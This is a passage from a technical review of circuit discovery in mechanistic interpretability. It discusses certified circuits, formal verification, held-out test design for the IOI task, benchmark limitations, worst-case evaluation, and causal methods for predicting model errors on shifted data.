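The brackets mean rounding down. The formula follows from a simple argument. Suppose two datasets differ by r examples. With probability p_del^r, a run deletes all of these examples, and the search then sees the same data in both cases. The probability of selecting a component can therefore differ between the two datasets by at most 1 − p_del^r. If it started above τ, it must still be above one half as long as:

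τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 0.5

Solving this for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, log(0.55)/log(0.6) is 1.17, which rounds down to r = 1. One edit can lower the probability by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it by 0.64, which would lose the majority.

A larger radius requires the method to delete far more data:

| τ | p_del | Ratio before rounding | r | Average number of examples left out of 100 |
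|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 50.8 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 59.5 | 59 | 1 |

To reach r = 59 with τ = 0.95, p_del has to be at least 0.55 to the power 1/59, or about 0.99.

The paper's theorem states that a component marked "in" will still be "in" after up to r edits, but the proof shows only that the component will keep a majority. Suppose the search selects a component in every run on the original data, but never when a particular new image is present. Once that image is added, the component will appear only in the runs that delete the image, which are 60% of runs when p_del = 0.6. The component still has a majority, but the method now abstains, so this single edit removes it from the certified circuit.

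### The deletion rate changes what the vote tests

At a moderate deletion rate, each run still averages over many examples, so the vote mainly detects sampling noise. At a very high rate, each run uses only one or two examples, so a component has to matter on nearly every example individually to pass the vote.

Whether the method certifies the specialised head depends on p_del. Suppose the dataset has 25 prompts from each of the four templates, the head always has the effects in the table above, and the search keeps any head whose average effect is above 0.3. With p_del = 0.6, a run keeps about 40 prompts, nearly always including enough from template 1 to lift the average above the threshold. The head gets about 99% of the votes, so the method certifies it as "in". With p_del = 0.99, the head passes only when a prompt from template 1 survives, which happens in about 35% of the runs that keep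 any prompts, so the method abstains and leaves the head out of the circuit.

With a mixed dataset and a high deletion rate, *Certified Circuits* can filter out input-specific components without anyone labelling the templates. But a high deletion rate leaves each run very little data for finding a circuit. With 100 prompts and p_del = 0.99, about 37% of runs would keep no prompts. If the search returned an empty circuit for those runs, no component could pass a threshold of 0.85 or higher, so the software must handle them differently.

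The image experiments show that deleting too much lowers accuracy. With 50 images per class, accuracy dropped noticeably at radii of 11 and 59, where most runs had three images or fewer. With 1,000 images per class, circuits certified at a radius of 59 did better than ordinary ones on every test set.

### The reported results

The main image experiment used ResNet-101, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, such as "African crocodile" or "digital watch". For each of 100 classes, the researchers used 50 photographs to find a circuit made of channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. The ordinary search ranked the channels in each layer by their relevance to the class and kept a fixed share. To test a circuit, the researchers set every channel outside it to zero and counted how often the network still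 predicted the class.

The vision experiments tested the same circuits on four shifted datasets. ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, OOD-CV has unusual settings and poses, ImageNet-C has blurred images, and ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes. The language experiments used GPT-2 small with EAP-IG, and their shifted prompts added distracting text.

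| Test data | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's accuracy | Certified circuit's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's size | Certified circuit's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
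| IOI, shifted | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80% | 49% |
| Harder IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Harder IOI, shifted | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| Greater-Than, shifted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

Sizes are shares of all channels for ResNet-101 and of all 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small.

The image results look impressive, but the ImageNet row uses the same photographs for discovery and testing. Every row also shows the result for whichever circuit size had the best accuracy on that test set. Both methods benefit from this choice of size, so it affects their absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

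The gains also depend heavily on how the search scores channels. When it ranked them by activation instead of relevance, certification raised accuracy from 80% to 82% on ImageNet and from 20% to 36% on ImageNet-A, still far below the 94% in the table. On a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

On the language tasks, the main benefit of certification is smaller circuits. The certified Greater-Than circuit has about 325 edges, compared with about 1,300 for the ordinary one. But the IOI circuit with the best score on shifted prompts contains nearly half the edges in the model, which is hard to call an explanation. The largest gain in accuracy, from 85% to 91%, amounts to six prompts out of 100, so it could easily be due to chance. The reported scores are also the best of nine combinations of τ and p_del tried for each test set,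 although circuits at the three largest radii performed almost identically.

The threshold seems to add to the benefit of averaging. When the researchers kept every channel that won a simple majority in the same 1,000 runs, accuracy improved over the ordinary search but stayed well below that of the certified circuits on all five image datasets. They also repeated the search on the shifted photographs. The certified circuits from these searches generally overlapped more with their ImageNet counterparts than the uncertified ones did, except on ImageNet-O, where the results varied widely between classes. This overlap supports the claim of a more stable core independently of the accuracy scores.

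### A cue that every example shares

For "digital watch", many of the channels that certification left out responded to images of hands and wrists, while the certified ones responded to images of watch faces and dials. Dropping the unstable channels raised the circuit's accuracy by 26%.

The method could drop the wrist channels only because the search didn't select them consistently. If every photograph showed the watch on a wrist, the wrist channels could receive all 1,000 votes.

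A large radius can keep a wrongly selected component in place. Suppose the subject and the last noun in the agreement prompts are always both singular or both plural, and every run of the search selects a head that tracks the last noun. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.99, someone could add 59 prompts in which the two nouns differ in number, and the head would still be guaranteed selection in a majority of runs, even though those prompts should make a researcher doubt it.

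### Would a circuit that always names the class pass?

*Certified Circuits* measures each image circuit's accuracy only on pictures labelled with its own class. A crocodile circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every picture would therefore score 100%. Something like this could plausibly happen, because the search keeps the channels most relevant to crocodiles and the test sets the others to zero, including many that support rival classes. The remaining network may then favour "crocodile" whatever the picture shows.

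The results on two of the shifted datasets support this worry. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao et al., 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs of ImageNet classes that excludes those a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The full ResNet-101 classifies only 7% of these photographs correctly, so a circuit that classifies 94% correctly isn't reproducing the model's behaviour. The circuit may have removed misleading cues, as the researchers who studied it suggest, or it may be biased towards predicting its own class.

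For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 nevertheless assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. One example is a Tyrannosaurus rex, which resembles the ImageNet class "triceratops". A good classifier should be unsure about these pictures. The dataset's labels on Hugging Face are ordinary ImageNet classes such as goldfish, jellyfish and triceratops, so an accuracy of 98% means that the circuits almost always named a class that wasn't in the picture. The certified circuits scored five points higher than ordinary ones on this dataset, which means they made this mistake more often.

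Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test each circuit on pictures of the other 99 classes to count how often it wrongly names its own class. Without this test, the image results can't show whether a circuit recognises crocodiles better or is more biased towards the answer "crocodile". The language results don't have this weakness, because the correct name changes from prompt to prompt and a fixed answer would usually be wrong.

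Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, show what such a test can reveal. They trained a small transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, found a circuit for each, and ran the circuits on related operations as well as their own. Here are the accuracies for four of the circuits:

| Circuit | Copy the string | Repeat it twice | Reverse it | Swap first and last symbols |
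|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Repeat | 90% | 86% | 12% | 21% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 27% | 94% |

The reverse circuit does almost nothing except reverse strings. The repeat circuit can also copy, which makes sense because repeating a string involves copying it. If Mondorf and colleagues had tested each circuit only on its own operation, all four would have looked equally specific.

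### Certifying a fixed circuit instead

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a particular circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount. This guarantee differs from the one in *Certified Circuits*, which concerns whether a search would keep selecting the same components if the dataset changed.

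In simplified form, the requirement is:

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region

Here δ is the largest difference between the circuit's output and the full network's output that the researcher will accept. Testing a finite sample of images can't prove that the difference stays within δ across the whole region, because the region contains infinitely many images. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. Their search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the software can prove that the difference stays within δ without it.

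They compared these circuits with ones from a similar search that checked only sampled inputs:

| Dataset | Components, sampled search | Components, proved search | Sampled circuits that met the requirement | Average time for the proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
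| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

Every circuit from the proved search met the requirement, with only one to three more components on average than circuits from the sampled search. The sampled search took less than a second but usually returned circuits that failed somewhere in the region. A circuit can therefore match the network on every example a researcher tries and still diverge on almost identical inputs.

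The same technique can cover the values that researchers substitute for the excluded components. Hadad and colleagues proved that the circuit's output would stay close to the network's for any values those components could take in the region, rather than testing only zeros or averages. Circuits found with zero ablation met this condition 38–58% of the time, and those found with mean ablation met it 33–63% of the time.

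Hadad and colleagues also identify a type of unnecessary component that varied data can't expose. In their toy network, six components combine two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are at 1, and it always equals x₂. One component simply passes on x₂, so it would be enough by itself. Two others both pass on x₁ and cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one gives wrong answers, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both, even if it checks every possible input. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if the region and the replacement values meet certain conditions, because adding components then never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

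The comparison with the full network also makes it harder for a circuit to pass by exaggerating one answer, because it would fail if its logits moved too far from the network's, even on pictures of its own class. But the proofs cover only small image networks, because current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. The regions are also narrow. They cover slight changes to each pixel, which can't remove a watch from a wrist. To find out whether a circuit relies on the wrist, a researcher needs pictures of watches on tables and of wrists without watches.

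## How should a held-out dataset differ from the discovery dataset?

Pictures of watches on tables are a useful test because they differ from the original photographs in one planned way: they don't show a wrist. Mueller recommends controlled differences like this but doesn't explain how to choose them.

### What makes a shift controlled?

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, June 2026) recommends testing explanations under shifts in the data that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. An explanation that describes a real mechanism should still predict what the model does on such data. This recommendation comes from a passage on interpretability in a paper that mainly argues researchers should study how models develop during training.

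The held-out prompts should be ones where the proposed mechanism still applies but the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A failure on prompts where the mechanism no longer applies doesn't count against it, and a pass doesn't count against a shortcut that also gives the right answer. A researcher therefore has to name a rival explanation before building the dataset.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that one neuron makes it choose the masculine "el", and that in the researcher's data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would suggest bias in the model, or to the person's gender, which would not. Sentences about male teachers and female doctors would separate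 the two explanations, but more sentences about male doctors would fit both.

### Explanations that fit only their own data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* how much better an explanation can look than it is when tested on familiar data. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open, and an attention head in the second layer does this.

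Researchers often try to understand such a head by simplifying it. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications and checked whether the simplified model still made the same predictions as the original:

- They kept only the few most important directions in the head's query and key vectors.
- They grouped these vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the head put all its attention on the token with the highest score.

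The simplified model, which kept only four directions, agreed with the original on nearly 100% of strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The third simplification, by contrast, matched the original model on new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original was right about 75% of the time on those deeper strings, and the simplified version was right slightly more often. An explanation that holds under one kind of distribution shift can therefore fail under another.

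The experiment also shows why shifts need careful control. The strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 brackets, so a drop in performance on new patterns could have been due to length. Friedman and colleagues therefore split the strings with new patterns into those with up to 32 brackets and those with more, and the simplified models did worse on both.

A similar gap appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest for predictions that require precise copying or matching, such as repeating a variable name. When one attention head that helps with such copying was simplified, agreement with the original model was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. But more deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

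The researchers used small models and simplified one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger failures.

### Five held-out sets for an IOI circuit

The IOI task can show what a series of controlled shifts looks like. Suppose a researcher has found a circuit using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", always with the recipient named first. The proposed mechanism is Wang and colleagues' algorithm, which outputs the name that occurs only once. These invented held-out sets run from the weakest test to the strongest:

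| Change | Example | What a pass would show | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | When Alice and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to | The circuit isn't tied to the original names | Some components respond only to particular names |
| New wording | After Mary and John left the library, John handed a book to | The circuit doesn't need the original phrases | The circuit relies on certain words or positions |
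| New order | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | The circuit isn't just copying the first name | The circuit copies the first name, or the model handles this order differently |
| New domain | Mary and John signed the lease in March. In April, John sent the deposit to | The circuit works beyond simple stories | Something about the new texts matters, but it is unclear what |
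| Shortcut gives the wrong answer | John went to the store, and there John met Mary and gave a drink to | The circuit does more than reject the last name | The circuit may reject only the last name |

The fifth set distinguishes Wang and colleagues' algorithm from a specific shortcut, "output the name that isn't the last one mentioned". This shortcut gives the right answer on every discovery prompt and on the first four held-out sets, so a circuit that used it could pass them all. In the fifth set, the last name is Mary, so the shortcut gives "John", while the algorithm still gives "Mary" because John is the only name that occurs twice.

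The new-domain set is the least controlled of the five. Its example changes the topic, the number of sentences and the distance between the names, any of which could cause a failure. The prompt "When Mary and John signed the lease, John sent a cheque to" would change the topic but keep the structure. Ordinary legal letters would test more realistically how widely the circuit works, but they would make it harder to find out why it fails.

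New wording can also make a circuit fail simply because the token positions have changed. If the researcher defined the circuit at the tenth token, adding a word before it would move the relevant token to a later position. Wang and colleagues avoid this by defining positions by their role in the sentence, such as the second mention of the giver.

*MIB* notes that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. The researcher should therefore corrupt all five sets in the same way, for example by changing the second "John" to "Bob". Otherwise, a drop in the score could come from the different corruptions.

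A correct answer on the fifth set wouldn't prove that the circuit used the proposed algorithm, so the researcher should also remove the heads that detect repeated names. If the circuit still outputs "Mary", it must have computed the answer another way.

### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark holds out

*MIB*'s IOI data use 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. *MIB* divides all of these into training, validation, public test and private test groups, and no template, name, object or place appears in more than one group. Researchers can't see the private test prompts, so they have to upload their circuits for scoring.

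This is a much better test than scoring a circuit on its own discovery prompts, but it covers only the first two rows of the table above. The private prompts still have two names, one of which occurs twice, and the last name mentioned is always the wrong answer, so a circuit that used the last-name shortcut could do well on them.

The public prompts also reuse some of Wang and colleagues' original templates and words, so they aren't a fully held-out test of a circuit found on the original data.

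*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) used the private prompts to compare new methods for finding circuits. It reports only private scores, so its results rank the methods but don't show how much each method's score dropped when the names and wording changed. It suggests comparing the methods on narrower kinds of data to learn when and why each works.

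### Does the full model still do the task?

A circuit can't explain how a model does a task that the model can't do. Arad and colleagues therefore included only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. The researcher has to repeat this check on the held-out set, because a small change to the data can make the model fail the task. *MIB* includes simple multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. When *MIB* replaced these labels with random letters, accuracy fell from 100% to 52% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and from 100% to 70% for Gemma-2 2B. If a Qwen circuit failed on the random letters, the reason might be that Qwen often answers these questions wrongly.

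The result of this check can depend on how answers are scored. On IOI, Llama-3.1 8B produced the right name 71% of the time when it could output any word, but 100% of the time when it had to choose between the two names. The 100% figure is the relevant one for a circuit scored by the difference between the two names' logits.

On prompts designed to defeat a shortcut, a wrong answer from the model is also informative, so the researcher should compare the circuit with the model as well as with the right answer. On the fifth IOI set, there are four possible results:

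| Full model | Circuit | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | The explanation has survived this rival |
| Mary | John | The circuit leaves out something the model uses |
| John | John | The circuit matches the model, but the proposed algorithm is wrong for these prompts |
| John | Mary | The circuit gives the right answer but doesn't describe the model |

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small came close to the last case. On prompts that mention both names twice, its output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did.

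For one of its two tracks, *MIB* discards every example that the model gets wrong. This makes failures easier to interpret, but removes the examples needed to test whether an explanation predicts the model's mistakes.

### Random circuits as a baseline

A circuit's faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the score of a random circuit of the same size. On two sets of exam questions, MMLU and ARC Challenge, *Query Circuits* (2025) found that both random circuits and the edges left over after removing the discovered circuit scored about 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0. A circuit that scored 0.2 on held-out exam questions might therefore be no better than a random one.

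Scores that combine many circuit sizes can mislead even more. *MIB* measures the area under the faithfulness curve at sizes from 0.1% of the model's edges to 100%. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50%. The full model always scores 1, so the straight line between the last two points adds an area of:

0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25

Random circuits for GPT-2 small on IOI scored 0.25. One method that ranks individual neurons scored 0.28, which is barely better than random, though it could be mistaken for partial success. EAP-IG scored 1.85.

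*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) developed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits tested, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria well, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

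### Testing the old circuit and finding a new one

If a circuit scores 0.60 on the held-out set, it may be missing something, or no circuit of that size may do any better on those prompts. To tell which, the researcher has to run the search again on new prompts of the held-out kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures the difference:

shortfall = new circuit's faithfulness − old circuit's faithfulness

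Both circuits are scored on the same test prompts, which neither search used. If the new circuit scores 0.62, the old one has lost very little performance because of the shift. If the new circuit scores 0.95, the old one lacks something that matters on these prompts.

The study used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it. Each comparison varied one aspect of a task, such as the number of people in an IOI sentence.

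The box task shifted the data gradually by moving the question from the first box in the list to the eighth. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth had an index of 0.41. Circuits also transferred less well between positions that were further apart. A researcher who tested the first box's circuit only on the second box might have concluded that it worked for the whole task.

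The new circuit's edges and its score are separate results. The copying experiments on Pythia showed that a second search can return different edges even when the old circuit still works.

### Keeping the held-out set out of the search

A dataset stops being held out once a researcher uses it to choose a threshold, a circuit size or a method. Suppose ten circuits are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 0.03. The best of the ten scores will be about 0.05 too high on average, just by chance. *Certified Circuits* has this weakness in its image results, because it reports results for whichever circuit size did best on each test set.

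The circuit with the better faithfulness score on the discovery prompts sometimes does worse on held-out prompts. In one group of such cases in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, choosing the circuit by that score alone lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

The usual solution is to use three datasets. The researcher finds circuits on the first, chooses between them on the second, and tests the chosen circuit on the third only once. If a circuit fails on the last-name prompts and the researcher adds edges to fix it, the repaired circuit also needs to be tested on new prompts.

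### Worst cases

A high average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for such prompts in three published circuits: the ones for IOI and Greater-Than, and one for completing Python documentation. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's for all million pairs:

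| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit did worst on an ordinary IOI prompt in which Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them", and "Tiffany" wasn't among the circuit's top three.

These averages are high partly because the researchers let any clean prompt be paired with any corrupted prompt, so the place and the object could change as well as the names. They argue that this is fair, since the IOI algorithm doesn't use the place or the object. When they paired the prompts as in the original dataset, the mean for IOI fell to 0.59. Even then, the worst pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

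A large divergence doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In all ten of the worst cases for Greater-Than, the circuit and the model had the same first choice. Most of these prompts had a start year such as 1694, which leaves only a few valid end years, so small changes in probability produce a large divergence.

Worst cases can suggest what to test next. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the bad IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same sentence about Justin kissing Erica. The remaining four pairs involve a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman, while the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so the cause could be gender instead of romance. A controlled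 test would change the object and the names separately.

The maximum divergence is hard to compare between studies because it tends to rise as the sample grows. A high percentile is more stable, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that with 1,049 independent prompts, the sixth-highest divergence has a 95% chance of being above the true 99th percentile. A researcher could report this sixth-highest value next to the average, along with the prompts that produced the highest values.

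### Was the circuit ever meant for other prompts?

One objection to all these tests is that a circuit describes only the prompts on which researchers found it. If Wang and colleagues claim only that 26 heads produce most of the logit difference on sentences from their 15 templates, the circuit's failure on legal letters doesn't refute that claim.

There are good reasons to make such a limited claim. Wu and colleagues found that different templates can activate different circuits, so a circuit that is right for one template may be wrong for another. Someone shrinking a model for a single fixed use may also not care how it behaves in other uses.

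But the defence doesn't cover a more general description of the same circuit. Wang and colleagues also say that the circuit implements an algorithm for finding the indirect object, and that algorithm isn't specific to stores or drinks. They tested whether the name movers copy names in general by simulating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also say that one reason to study mechanisms is to better predict out-of-distribution behaviour. Prompts with new names, new wording or the last-name shortcut are fair tests of these broader claims.

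The defence also doesn't apply to failures on the original prompts, such as the extreme cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso still found with the original pairing.

Researchers should also decide which prompts a claim covers before they test it. Otherwise, they could respond to any failure by limiting the claim to the prompts on which the circuit worked. If the IOI circuit failed when the giver's name came first, it would be reasonable to narrow the claim to sentences that name the recipient first, but testing that new claim would require new prompts.

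## Do causal findings predict what a model does on unfamiliar inputs?

A held-out test checks whether a circuit still matches the model after the prompts change. A harder test is to use findings from familiar inputs to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be predictive, as well as falsifiable and reproducible.

Two studies tried to predict how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and they seem to disagree about how much causes matter. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that the features that cause a model's answers best predict when those answers will be wrong. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found attention patterns that predict which rule a model will follow,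 even though some of these patterns work against that rule.

### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks. For each task, earlier research had proposed a variable that the model computes on the way to its answer:

| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed variable |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Output the name that occurs only once | Whether that name came first or second |
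| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether the price passes each bound |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter | Whether to refuse |

They first had to find where the model stores each variable. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream and patches only the part of the activation that lies along them:

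new activation = base + P(test − base)

Here "base" and "test" are the activations on two different prompts, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the first carries the variable. If the base is (2, 5) and the test is (−3, 1), the new activation is (−3, 5). DAS adjusts the directions so that these patches change the answer as changing the variable should. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that succeed.

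The first prediction method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable from a new prompt still controls the answer. On IOI, it works like this:

1. Choose a base prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "Alice and Peter were working at the shop. Peter decided to give a book to". The answer is Alice, the first name.
2. Run the model on the test prompt, such as "Mary and John were working at the office. Mary decided to give a pen to". The answer is John, the second name.
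3. Copy the position variable from the test run into the base run. If the model computed "second" on the test prompt, the base run should now output "Peter".
4. Repeat this with other base prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the expected name.

A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly on the test prompt, so its answer there is more likely to be wrong.

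Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't need the extra runs. Researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the directions that DAS found. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives "second" a probability of 0.98, the method predicts that the model will answer correctly. A probability of 0.55 means the activation lies close to the boundary between "first" and "second", which suggests the model will make a mistake.

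Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't use causal information. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own output. The other uses a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The probe's input is usually the activation at the last token of the prompt.

### Results on familiar and shifted prompts

The measure was AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On prompts like those used to find the variable, the causal methods had no consistent lead:

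| Task | Best confidence score | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| IOI | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| RAVEL | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 | 0.603 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |

They then made two shifted versions of each task that kept the task itself the same. "Out of distribution" here means different from the prompts used to find the variable, whatever the model saw in training. The changes included typos, Chinese names and new wording, and Huang and colleagues chose ones that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifted sets and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Four of the sets show the range:

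| Shift | Best confidence score | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag with another currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| RAVEL with both worked examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU with a fifth option, "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP with new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

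The clearest evidence comes from RAVEL, where Huang and colleagues varied the country in the two worked examples. The model was right 89% of the time with cities from Vietnam and 72% of the time with cities from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

The near-perfect IOI score is less impressive than it looks. Step 3 requires an expected position, which the researcher can take from the prompt or the model's answer. A researcher who takes it from the prompt already knows the right name and could check the model's output instead.

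Counterfactual simulation also requires a good guess about what the model computes. Its advantage was small on MMLU, where the questions share no structure except their multiple-choice format. Value probing uses the same directions but was usually worse than the other causal methods.

### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both methods on a different problem. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each program was correct. The methods had to predict whether that verdict was right. Campos and colleagues trained them on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on the other two:

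| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the full activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the non-causal ones. After a bigger shift, from programming contests to practical tasks that use software libraries, all three trained methods did worse than guessing on Qwen, scoring between 0.453 and 0.485.

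The advantage on Qwen seems to come from the directions that DAS found. At the layer Campos and colleagues chose, value probing scored 0.70 to 0.75 on new languages with those directions and 0.48 to 0.61 with the same number of random directions. Reading the directions also worked as well as patching them, unlike in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

But strong control over the answer didn't guarantee good predictions. In some layers of gpt-oss, interchange accuracy was above 0.9, yet the directions predicted correct verdicts no better than random directions did. Huang and colleagues had found that some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but only weakly predicted mistakes. This is probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

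Most of Qwen's predictable errors also came from hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on the same problem, every trained method scored about 0.62 on new languages. The causal methods mainly identified problems that the model judged unreliably.

*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) uses interventions without training on right and wrong answers. It measures how sensitive an answer is to small changes inside the model, and finds that correct answers withstand larger changes on average than wrong ones for every model and dataset tested.

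### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues asked which of two rules a model had learned. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, c(j) the number of closing brackets, and n the length of the string. The rules are:

- **Counting:** accept the string if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting:** accept the string if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

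The string "())(" separates them:

| Symbols read so far | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 |
|) | 1 | 2 |
|)( | 2 | 2 |

The totals match, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "()((", so a model could learn either rule and get them all right. The models had one to three layers and varied in random seed, number of heads and weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

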